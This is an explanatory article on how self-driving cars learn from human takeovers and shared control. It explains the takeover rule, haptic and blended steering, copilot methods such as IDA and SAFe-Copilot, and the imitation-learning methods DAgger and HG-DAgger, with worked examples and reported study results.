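# Human intervention in learning to drive: shared control, copilot optimisation and intervention-aware training

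## How a car learns to drive, and where a person can step in

Some self-driving cars follow rules that engineers wrote, while others learn to drive from recordings of human drivers or from their own practice. While a car learns, a person is often ready to take the wheel to prevent a crash. Each takeover also leaves a record of what the car was about to do, what the person did instead, and when the person decided to act. Researchers have found many ways to use these records to train the car, and they call the field human-in-the-loop learning.

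The field's vocabulary is untidy. In the introduction to *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) credit human-in-the-loop frameworks with "intervention-aware training, copilot optimization, and curriculum shaping", but also call the approach "largely reactive". To judge that criticism, readers need to know what each method does with a human action, and explaining this takes a few terms from machine learning.

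### State, action and policy

A learning car works in short time steps. At each step it has a state, meaning the information it holds about its situation, and produces an action, meaning a setting of the controls. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small two-seat electric car to follow a lane. The car's state was the picture from one forward-facing camera plus its speed and steering angle. Its action was a target speed in km/h and a steering angle between −1 and 1.

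The policy is the rule that turns the state into the action. It is written π(s) = a or, if the rule involves chance, π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside the network until its actions are good. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning differ in what counts as a good action.

### Imitation learning and distribution shift

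In imitation learning, a good action is the one the human driver took. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes collecting the data in CARLA, a driving simulator. A person looks at a first-person view of a town, drives with a real steering wheel and pedals, and presses buttons to signal intended turns. The computer stores each picture with the driver's action at that moment. Training then raises the probability that the policy π gives to the human's action a_h in each recorded state s, by minimising the average of −log π(a_h | s).

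Problems start when the policy trained to copy a human driver drives by itself. A competent driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain very few examples of a car with two wheels over the line. When the policy makes a small steering error, the car ends up in a slightly unfamiliar situation, and the policy makes a bigger error. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives is called distribution shift. Theorists have put bounds on how fast the errors accumulate.

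For *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) recorded an hour of expert driving, about 36,000 steps, in another simulator, MetaDrive. The expert reached the destination on 98% of drives, but a policy that copied the recordings reached it on 1% of test drives. An hour is not much data, so distribution shift is probably not the whole explanation, but it's the one researchers in this field consider first.

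One partial remedy is to put mistakes into the data on purpose. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) added random pushes to the steering during recording. A push had a 0.1 probability of starting in any given second and lasted between half a second and two seconds. The recordings then contained recoveries as well as smooth driving. A person who takes over from a drifting car also provides an example of recovery, but from drift caused by the policy itself.

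### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The reward is a number the car receives at each step, and training looks for the policy that collects the most of it over time. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward and ended the drive when the safety driver took over, so the total came to roughly the distance covered before a person had to step in. (A takeover was thus already part of the learning signal in 2018, in the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car, by Kendall and colleagues' own account.)

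Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The lane-following car used γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counted about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one.

The value function Q(s, a) is the discounted total the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It obeys a recursive equation,

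Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ],

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next state and E means the average over what might happen. Suppose every step on the road pays 1, γ is 0.9, and the car is coming up to a bend. If it turns in and stays on the road for good, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it holds the wheel straight it stays on the road for three more steps, say, and collects 2.71. Both actions pay the same at the next step. Q is what tells them apart, and later methods lean on it heavily, because a human takeover can label an action as high or low in Q even when no reward exists.

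The replay buffer stores past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, so that training can reuse them. The car can therefore train many times on the last moments before the safety driver grabbed the wheel. Kendall and colleagues most often sampled the steps where the estimate of Q had been furthest off.

### Why a car can't simply practise

A car that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, such as leaving the road, to learn to avoid them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave a reinforcement learner 10 million simulated steps, about 12 days of continuous driving. On the hardest task in the town where it trained, it still averaged only 0.42 km between collisions with fixed objects. It completed 7% of its drives on that task, against 83% for an imitation learner with 14 hours of data. Algorithms have since improved, but the best plain reinforcement learner in the 2022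 comparison by Li and colleagues still had about 2,770 safety violations in training before it could succeed on 82% of test drives. That would be unacceptable on a public road, but *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) mentions two ways to train on a real car, using either an automatic system that takes control when the car strays from the road or a safety driver.

The reward is also hard to design, because somebody has to reduce progress, safety, the law, fuel, comfort and the interests of people outside the car to one number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right balance depends on region, weather and type of road. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published driving rewards to compare the total score of a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that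 never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crashing car the higher one.

MetaDrive's standard reward fails this test as well. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) defines it as forward movement, plus a tenth of the car's speed as a fraction of its maximum, plus a final +10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. The simulator also keeps a separate count of collisions for algorithms that can use one. If movement counts in metres, a car that drives 200 metres and then hits something collects at least 195, while the parked car gets 0. Results like this make it appealing to drop the written reward and learn from the person's takeovers instead.

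### The takeover rule

Most of these methods share one line of arithmetic. At each step the policy produces an action a_n. The person either lets it through or overrides it with an action a_h. An indicator I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and the vehicle executes

a = I · a_h + (1 − I) · a_n.

The 2022 copilot method and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) both use this rule. The invented example below shows the rule over five steps, as a car drifts right towards a parked van. The numbers are steering commands, from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right).

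| Step | Situation | Car's action a_n | I | Human's action a_h | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road clear | 0.00 | 0 | – | 0.00 |
| 2 | Car starts to drift right | +0.10 | 0 | – | +0.10 |
| 3 | Person takes the wheel | +0.15 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 4 | Person steers past the van | −0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 | Person lets go | 0.00 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

At step 3 the sum is 1 × (−0.40) + 0 × (+0.15) = −0.40. The policy still computes an action during the takeover, but the vehicle doesn't execute it. Steps 3 and 4 therefore each yield a pair of actions, the one the policy computed and the one the person took. Those two steps of human driving are the partial demonstration.

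The drift began at step 2, where I is 0. A learner that treats I as an accurate record of the person's judgement will count step 2 as acceptable and step 4 as an error, even though the car was already steering left by itself at step 4. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that people react late and sometimes take over for no good reason. Kendall and colleagues had already faced a similar problem on their test road. Their safety driver sometimes had to end a drive because someone else wanted to use the road, so they built an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the earlier policy.

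### Three questions to ask of any framework

- Who decides when the person acts? This is the gate. The person may decide (human-gated), or software may call for help (agent-gated).
- How do the two divide control? Under the takeover rule I is 0 or 1, so one party has all of it. If a number α between 0 and 1 takes the place of I, both steer at once and α is the person's authority. Wasif and colleagues use the same blending formula, but the second party there is a software safety layer, and the human override sits on top.
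- What does the learner take from it? It could take the human's action as an example, the takeover as a penalty, the pair of actions as a preference, or nothing.

In shared control, the person and the automation act at the same time and split authority between them. The automation may or may not learn from this. In copilot optimisation, the person decides when to take over and then has full control. The learner treats the person's actions as better than its own and tries to reduce the need for takeovers. Intervention-aware training leaves open who or what decides when the person steps in and how control is divided. It requires only that the training rule treat the intervention itself as information, for instance by giving takeover steps extra weight. Curriculum shaping also leaves both open, and uses interventions or other signs of difficulty to help choose which situations the car practises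 next.

These labels overlap. The 2022 copilot method is intervention-aware by any reasonable reading, and nothing stops somebody from adding a curriculum to it.

### The simulators and the measures

Most of the experiments take place in the simulators MetaDrive or CARLA. MetaDrive builds each map by joining randomly chosen road blocks, such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. If a new block makes roads cross where they shouldn't, MetaDrive tries another. Researchers can test a policy on maps it has never seen. The car typically receives 240 distance readings in a ring around it, its own speed and heading, and the direction of the next checkpoints. The graphics are plain, and the simulation runs at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC.

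In their MetaDrive experiments, Li and colleagues found that training on more generated maps raised success on new generated maps but not on real road scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, so a good MetaDrive score is weak evidence of how well a car will drive on real streets.

CARLA has more realistic graphics and hand-built towns. The original release had two towns, with 2.9 km of road in Town 1 for training and 1.4 km in Town 2 for testing, and the copilot experiments still used that split. CARLA remains widely used, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a standard platform and runs version 0.9.15 on six towns.

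Four measures keep coming back:

- Success rate is the share of test drives that reach the destination. The details differ. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' tests the car had to arrive within the time that the best route takes at 10 km/h, and a collision did not end the drive, so a "successful" car may have hit something on the way. MetaDrive's basic task ends at a crash, while its safety task lets the car carry on.
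- Safety violations are mostly collisions. In MetaDrive each one adds 1 to a running cost. Papers report either the total over the whole of training or the average per test drive, and the two can differ by orders of magnitude. The human expert in the 2022 study averaged 0.16 per drive.
- Takeover rate is the share of steps in a drive during which the person is in control. In the example above it is 2 out of 5, or 40%. It depends on the person as well as the car, since a nervous supervisor pushes it up. Critics of California's official "miles per disengagement" figure for road tests raise a similar objection, as Knox and colleagues report: the figure ignores how hard the driving was and what the takeover averted.
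- The number of human-driven steps is the total amount of demonstration that training used up. In the 2022 copilot experiments it came to 8,316 steps out of 30,000 on average, in about 50 minutes.

The last two measures leave out much of the human effort. The person in those 50 minutes drove for just over a quarter of the steps but had to watch all of them. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) identifies the demands of continuous oversight as an obstacle to large-scale use. Cai and colleagues show the supervisor the car's predicted path, partly to reduce the strain of constantly guessing what the car will do next.

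## Shared control: driver and automation steering together

Shared control is an alternative to the all-or-nothing takeover rule. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, trace the distinction between sharing and trading control to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots. A person and a computer share control when both are active at once, and trade control when they take turns. In supervisory control, the person only sets intermediate goals and leaves the machine to reach them.

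Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is an example of traded control. The driver hands over the pedals and takes them back when necessary, for example when the sensors can no longer detect the car ahead on a sharp bend. A shared-control version turns the sensor readings into a force on the gas pedal, so the driver can feel the gap closing. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues describe a trial of both systems on busy expressways around Minneapolis–Saint Paul. Drivers preferred the force-feedback pedal to cruise control and to driving unaided, mainly because the traffic kept forcing them to switch cruise control off and on.

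The 2018 paper also proposes a stricter definition of shared control, which requires a human and a robot to act together in one loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone in ideal conditions. A lane-departure beep doesn't qualify because it alerts the driver but doesn't steer. Takeovers don't qualify either, because the person is out of the loop until they take over. By this definition, the 2022 copilot method of Li and colleagues trades control between the human and the automation rather than sharing it.

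When the driver and the automation steer at the same time, unlike in a takeover, the command that reaches the wheels combines both inputs. A learning system therefore has to separate them to find out what the driver wanted. Many shared-control systems don't do this, and instead use the driver's input for the current command and then discard it.

### Sharing through the steering wheel

Engineers can mix the two inputs in software or let them meet physically in the steering wheel. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue for the wheel ("haptic" refers to touch). Driver and automation both exert force on it, and its position remains the steering command. The automation's force acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the automation recommends. In the simplest form its torque is

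T = K (θ_auto − θ),

where θ is the wheel's current angle, θ_auto is the recommended one and K is the stiffness of the spring. The 2011 paper calls this stiffness the level of haptic authority. At K = 0 the driver steers alone. If K is so high that the driver can't overpower the spring, the car steers itself.

A driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, with a stiffness K_arm that rises when the muscles tense. If these two springs are the only forces on the wheel, it settles at

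θ = (K_arm · θ_driver + K · θ_auto) / (K_arm + K).

That is a weighted average, in which the automation's share is K / (K_arm + K). With equal stiffness, the driver and the automation each have half. A driver who then tenses up and triples K_arm cuts the automation's share to a quarter without pressing a button. This formula leaves out the wheel's friction and the pull of the tyres. When software mixes the two inputs instead, the driver can't shift the balance by tensing up. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues point out that mixing in software also leaves final authority with the automation, and hides what the automation is doing unless the designers add other feedback.

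The stiffness K is hard to choose because drivers struggle to overpower a stiff spring and get little help from a weak one. According to a 2011 paper by Abbink, Mulder and Boer, most designers seem to have chosen it by trial and error, sometimes with good results. For example, a system by Griffiths and Gillespie improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand by about 29%. Abbink, Mulder and Boer's group in Delft made the spring stiffen as the car approached the edge of its lane. Drivers kept to the lane better and steered less, though some still resisted the wheel's force at times.

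The driver can also request a change in authority. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) modelled the interaction between driver and automation on a rider and horse. With loose reins, the rider lets the horse choose the way and feels through the reins what it is doing. To take a particular path, the rider grips tighter. A later flight-simulator version had two settings. With loose reins, the spring was stiff and the automation did most of the flying. If the pilot kept up a firm input, the system switched to tight reins, with a weaker spring.

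In these designs the driver's resistance changes the current command, and sometimes the stiffness, but the automation doesn't learn from it where to steer. Abbink, Mulder and Boer suggest controllers that learn an individual driver's preferences only as future work. They also concede that most studies compared haptic guidance with unaided driving rather than with other automation, and that researchers knew little about long-term effects such as overreliance and loss of skill. Seven years later, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues called the usual way of testing, including their own, "rather self-confirming", because researchers tested each system on the task they had built it for.

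### Blending commands, and the case it gets wrong

Work on remotely operated robots arrived at a similar average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, split assistance into two jobs: predicting what the user is trying to do, and arbitrating between the user's input and that prediction. For a car, the usual way to arbitrate is

command = (1 − α) · driver's input + α · automation's input.

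Here α is the automation's authority, so the driver's is 1 − α. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation*, α depends on the state, so the amount of help changes with the situation. Their user study suggested that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. According to *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019), other designers set α by how far the human's and the automation's commands differ. Wasif and colleagues make their blend depend on risk.

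Suppose a crate sits in the middle of an empty road, and the car must steer at least 0.3 in either direction to get past. The driver steers left at −0.4 and the automation steers right at +0.4. With α at 0.5, the command is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, and the car drives straight into the crate. For any α, the command is −0.4 + 0.8α, which clears the crate only if α is at most 0.125 or at least 0.875. Three quarters of the possible settings therefore cause a crash, although each party's own plan was safe.

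Averaging works when the safe commands form one unbroken range. They usually do in lane keeping. If two slightly different steering angles both keep the car in its lane, so does any angle between them. The crate splits the safe commands into two ranges with unsafe commands between them. Better estimates of confidence don't help unless they push α almost to 0 or 1, where either the driver or the automation is steering practically alone.

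A physical spring has the same weakness, although the driver can steer against the spring. When Griffiths and Gillespie placed objects in the path their lane-keeping system was following, drivers with haptic guidance worked harder and hit more objects than drivers without it.

One remedy is to let the person choose the side. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, used reinforcement learning to find an α that gives a robot's operator more authority at decision points where averaging would do harm, such as when there are two ways around an obstacle. They represented each option as a bell-shaped distribution over directions and detected decision points from the number of peaks.

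Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe similar work on the steering wheel by Della Penna and colleagues at Delft. The team lowered the wheel's stiffness around the angle that would steer the car into the object, and made it negative in urgent cases. Negative stiffness pushes the wheel further in whichever direction it has started to turn, so a small movement by the driver determines which side of the object the car passes. The guidance then helps to complete the manoeuvre. In a driving simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than unaided drivers.

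The other remedy is to choose between whole plans, such as "pass on the left, then return to the lane" and "pass on the right, then return". The system scores both and executes one, so it never combines them into a path through the crate. It has to keep to its choice, because if it changed sides every tenth of a second, the car would weave down the middle and hit the crate.

### Letting the driver's action through unless it is bad

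A learned system can also avoid averaging by picking a single action at each step. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the person the pilot and the assisting software the copilot. (In copilot optimisation the human sits in the second seat, ready to take over from a policy that is learning to drive.) Their copilot works like this:

1. A neural network receives the state together with the pilot's input, and estimates the value Q of every available action.
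2. The copilot subtracts the lowest of these values from all of them, so that the worst action scores 0. Call the result Q′.
3. It keeps every action whose Q′ is at least (1 − λ) times the best Q′. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance for imperfect human input.
4. Of the actions it has kept, it executes the one closest to the pilot's.

The crate shows what this does. The values below are invented, and the driver asks for slight left.

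| Action | Q | Q′ | Kept at λ = 0.3 (Q′ at least 14)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 8 | 18 | Yes |
| Slight left | 2 | 12 | No |
| Straight | −10 | 0 | No |
| Slight right | 2 | 12 | No |
| Hard right | 10 | 20 | Yes |

The copilot executes hard left, which clears the crate on the side the driver chose. At λ = 0 it would keep only hard right and overrule that choice. At λ = 0.5 the threshold drops to 10, so the driver's slight left goes through unchanged, whether or not it is enough to clear the crate. The result depends heavily on the tolerance, which someone has to set.

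The network learns Q from a reward with two parts. One part is known in advance, such as a penalty for speed and tilt, and the other depends on whether the attempt succeeded. The copilot is not given the pilot's goal, so it has to infer it from how the pilot's inputs correlate with later success.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot couldn't see the flags, and on its own it landed between them 2.6% of the time. A simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded 15% of the time alone and 28.7% with the copilot, and the pilot's crash rate fell from 75% to 18.6%. Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot at a tolerance of 0.6. All twelve landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot. The human-copilot teams also succeeded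 more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often.

Four people also flew a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object that only they knew about. The copilot again raised success and reduced crashes, but Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because there were only four participants. Unusually, the tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise. By the rule above, a tolerance of 1 keeps every action, so the pilot's commands went through unchanged. The drone test was therefore closer to traded control, with key presses determining who was in control.

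Here the human's input does change the policy. Reddy and colleagues first trained the copilot without a person, then continued training it on data from the individual player. How much this second stage helps is less clear. In simulation, one pilot only signalled the direction of the landing site. A copilot trained with that pilot landed 46% of the time with it, while a copilot trained with the slow pilot never landed with that pilot. But the slow pilot did about as well with a copilot trained alone (29%) as with one trained with it (31%). In both cases the policy learns to assist, and it still needs the person's input after training because only the person knows the goal.

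### Stepping in only when every goal agrees

Reddy's copilot processes every action, including perfectly good ones. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, wanted a copilot that stays out of the way by default. Their method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance, has three trained parts. An expert policy learns the task in simulation with full knowledge of the goal, and supplies a value function Q. A copilot then learns from the expert's recorded actions, with the goal removed. It uses diffusion, which means that it adds random noise to the human's action and then removes noise step by step, until the result resembles something the expert would do. The third part is the gate, which lets the copilot's action a_c replace the pilot's action a_p only if

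Q(s, a_c | g) > Q(s, a_p | g) for every possible goal g.

If even one goal would make the human's action the better one, the human's action stands.

This works fairly well in the crate example. If the driver steers hard left and the copilot proposes hard right, the driver keeps control, because hard right may be better for a driver heading for an exit on the right but is worse for one heading left. If the driver steers straight at the crate, the copilot steps in, because a swerve to either side is better than a collision whatever the destination. Only one party's action reaches the vehicle at any step. The calculation is the same as in the takeover rule, except that the roles are reversed and software decides whose action is used.

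McMahan and colleagues also prove that the combination does at least as well on average as the pilot alone when the pilot is near-optimal, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot is very poor. However, the gate depends on the accuracy of the expert's Q. When they trained the expert without randomised starting positions, its values were poor in unfamiliar states and the assistance became less effective.

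Eight people played a version of Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. Each played 90 rounds under each of three conditions, without being told which was which.

| Outcome | Alone | Copilot always active | Copilot steps in selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the goal | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

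The always-active copilot in the middle column is an earlier diffusion design by Yoneda and colleagues. It often kept the spacecraft in the air until time ran out or landed it in the wrong place. Players preferred the selective version and felt more in control with it, but the selective version crashed more than twice as often, which would matter far more in a car than in a game.

In a second test, simulated pilots moved a two-jointed robot arm to targets. A pilot that sometimes acted at random hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with selective help. With the always-active copilot, the same pilot hit none, possibly because the copilot couldn't infer the target's exact location from the pilot's actions.

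McMahan and colleagues mention driving only as an illustration, and neither they nor Reddy and colleagues ran a driving test. The two systems use the person's input differently. McMahan and colleagues trained their gate once and used it unchanged for all eight players, so a player's input affected the current action but did not change the policy.

### Choosing between plans on the road

In *SAFe-Copilot*, Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of whole plans to driving. They combine the driver's and the automation's plans in words, arguing that averaging two paths may produce one that neither party intended.

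Nguyen and colleagues' software first turns the automation's planned path into a label such as "stop", "turn" or "drive forward", and the driver's actions into phrases such as strong braking or steering to the left. It then estimates the automation's uncertainty from how much its candidate paths differ within one camera frame and how much the average path shifts between frames. If the uncertainty is high, the software asks for the driver's input, but the driver can also intervene unasked. A vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, then receives the descriptions and three camera frames taken half a second apart. They used OpenAI's o3 for this step. The model infers what the driver is trying to do and selects the driver's plan, the automation's plan or a new one that merges the two. Conventional software then calculates the path and the steering.

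In one scenario, the driver steers left around an opening car door while traffic approaches. The model allowed the car to cross the solid yellow line temporarily and combined parts of the driver's and the automation's plans. Nguyen and colleagues also built a set of fixed rules for comparison, which never allowed a car to cross such a line and so rejected some safe manoeuvres.

The experiments took place in CARLA. In 40 prepared scenarios, a mock human proposed a correct plan 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. A plan counted as correct if the car avoided a collision and could finish its route. The system judged the human's plan correctly 100%, 93% and 90% of the time, respectively, compared with about 60% for the fixed rules. It never rejected a correct human plan, but with the least reliable human, one in five of the human plans it accepted was wrong.

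Nguyen and colleagues also ran an online survey in which 38 people viewed the scenarios and agreed with the chosen plan 92% of the time. When asked to arbitrate themselves, they rated the chosen plan as good as or better than their own idea in 85.7% of answers. The respondents had driven for 3.3 years on average and saw the same three still frames as the model, so the survey measures whether the choices look sensible to fairly new drivers with time to think.

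The broadest test covered 180 scenarios from Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA driving tests. An existing driving policy, VAD, had a collision rate of 46.1 alone and 38.9 with human input through SAFe-Copilot. Route completion rose from 65.5 to 74.2. Because the comparison is with the policy driving alone, it doesn't separate the benefit of the language model from the benefit of having any human help. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive trials with live drivers to future work. The results also don't cover the model's response time, which matters because a driver faced with an opening car door has a second or two to react.

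The driver's input affects more here than in simple blending, because it can change the plan for the next stretch of road. But it doesn't change the policy, so the planner will keep making the same mistake however often the driver corrects it.

### When the driver is the one who learns

Shared control can also teach the person. For Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, the automation is a skilled racing driver whose help fades as the student improves. Their simulator's steering wheel combines three torques:

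T = w₁ · T_auto + w₂ · T_road + w₃ · T_counter.

One torque pulls the wheel towards the automation's steering angle, a second imitates the feel of the road, and a third cancels the force that the student applies. At assistance level 100, the student's force ideally has no effect. The cancelling torque disappears by level 60. Below that, the automation's pull weakens, and at level 0 only the feel of the road remains. The automation controls the speed at every level.

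After each lap the system scores the student from 0 to 100 for completion, time and staying on the track. It then proposes a change in the assistance level of

ΔL = k (90 − score),

with k = 1.5 for scores of 90 or more and 0.8 below that. A score of 96 gives −9, and a score of 70 gives +16. The system limits the change to between −15 and +25, averages the result with a preset fading curve and keeps it within bounds. The last two of the 25 training laps are always unaided.

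Shen and colleagues assigned 48 people to three groups, which practised alone, with full assistance or with fading assistance. Everyone drove eight unaided laps before training and eight more after it, following a ten-minute break.

| Training | Score before | Score after | Average time of completed laps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 43.5 | 68.0 | 112.2 s |
| Full assistance | 39.2 | 63.4 | 111.9 s |
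| Fading assistance | 49.6 | 86.8 | 108.8 s |

The fading group completed every lap of the final test, while the other two groups completed just over 90%. The fading group had started somewhat ahead, though not significantly, but it also improved more, gaining about 37 points compared with 24 or 25 for the others. It is unknown whether the skill lasts longer than ten minutes or carries over to a real car.

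Shen and colleagues conclude from the middle row that haptic shared control alone isn't enough for effective training. That goes too far, because this group trained at level 100, where the wheel cancels whatever the student does and the car in effect steers itself. A fairer test of shared control without fading would keep the assistance at a middle level, where the student's steering still affects the car.

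The automation does not learn from the students. It uses their scores to adjust how hard it pulls on the wheel during the next lap, but the racing line it recommends comes from the same controller throughout.

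## Takeovers as corrected examples

In interactive imitation learning, researchers record what the driver did during a takeover, add it to the training data and train the policy to do the same in similar situations. They do this to correct distribution shift, which can be severe even when the policy copies the human almost perfectly.

### How far a copied policy can drift

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total cost. A policy π copies an expert π*, and picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε. This error rate is measured in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. Then

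J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the policy has at most a chance ε of making its first mistake. It may then be in a situation that the expert never encountered and its training didn't cover, so in the worst case every remaining step has a cost of 1. A first mistake therefore leads to a cost of at most T. Summed over the T steps, the expected cost is at most T × ε × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. That is already the maximum possible for a drive of 1,000 steps, so the bound gives no guarantee for a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

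This is a worst case, but it isn't an artefact of the proof. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. With the same two numbers, the formula for that example gives about 284 expected mistakes, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Errors usually compound less in a real car, because it can often steer back from a small one.

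### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into. They call the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and the computer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, mistakes included, and the computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels every one of those states with the action they would have taken.
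4. The computer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the one to keep.

In an optional variant, the car executes the expert's action with probability β at each step of the drive, and the learner's action otherwise. This probability shrinks from round to round.

The guarantee for DAgger is

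J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. On a wide, empty road u is small, because the expert soon has the car back in its lane. Apart from the constant, the same numbers give a bound of 1 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 if u is 1, and 10 if u is 10, instead of 1,000. If one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, u is as large as T and the bound is 1,000 again.

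The two error rates also measure different things. In DAgger's bound, ε is the error of the best available policy across the states that the learners visited, including difficult ones, so keeping it at 0.001 is harder. The proof also assumes that the number of rounds grows roughly with uT, that each round supplies unlimited drives, and that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which isn't true for neural networks.

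Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller steered the kart at a fixed speed from a shrunken image of the screen, and a human supplied the correct steering for each image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. A controller trained only on laps the human drove didn't improve with more laps, because those laps were similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and it never fell off after 15.

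A second test, on Super Mario Bros., shows the cause more clearly. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of Mario pressed against one. The controller trained to copy the expert often ended up in that position and stayed there. DAgger's later rounds of data included the position and the expert's way out of it.

### Why a driver can't label from the passenger seat

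A planning program can do step 3 easily, but a person finds it hard. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot task with 20 commands a second needs 600 labels per attempt, each a guess at the right command for a frozen moment.

Labelling live is no better, and it lets a half-trained policy drive a real car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that people steer by feedback: they turn the wheel a little, see what the car does and adjust. If the learner has control, the human's steering has no effect, so there is no feedback. If control switches at random between them, the car responds to only some of the human's movements. This feels to the driver like a lag in the steering, so they may overcorrect, and the computer stores the overcorrections as correct answers.

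### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to drive

In HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated"), the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. This is the takeover rule again, and only the steps with I = 1 join the training data. With squared error as the measure, training minimises the average of

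‖π(s) − a_h‖²

over the initial demonstrations and all the takeover steps so far. The learner's own steps go in the bin.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a random lane. The policy received seven numbers, such as the car's heading and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, and set the steering and speed. They trained the first policy by plain copying on 10,000 labelled steps. Each method then added about 2,000 labels in each of five more rounds, although the last HG-DAgger round added fewer because the policy needed so few takeovers. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further copying. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the human had control less of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag caused this, but they didn't test that explanation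 separately.

They also ran the three methods on a real car, an MG GS. The car was real but the road and the obstacles were simulated. One person watched the simulated scene and drove with a second steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored the car. The policies then drove five fixed layouts, with these totals over the first 5,000 recorded steps:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
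|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that the first two policies each drove about a kilometre. HG-DAgger therefore had one fewer collision and one fewer departure than DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues say that so little data limits the statistical significance. The difference between six departures and none is stronger evidence, but it shows only that recovery data helps.

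The timing of the takeovers has a use in HG-DAgger too, though it doesn't train the policy. The learner is a group of neural networks, and the spread of their answers measures the policy's doubt. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, drives that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as drives that started below it. (Other variants, such as SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, give software a say in when the human drives.)

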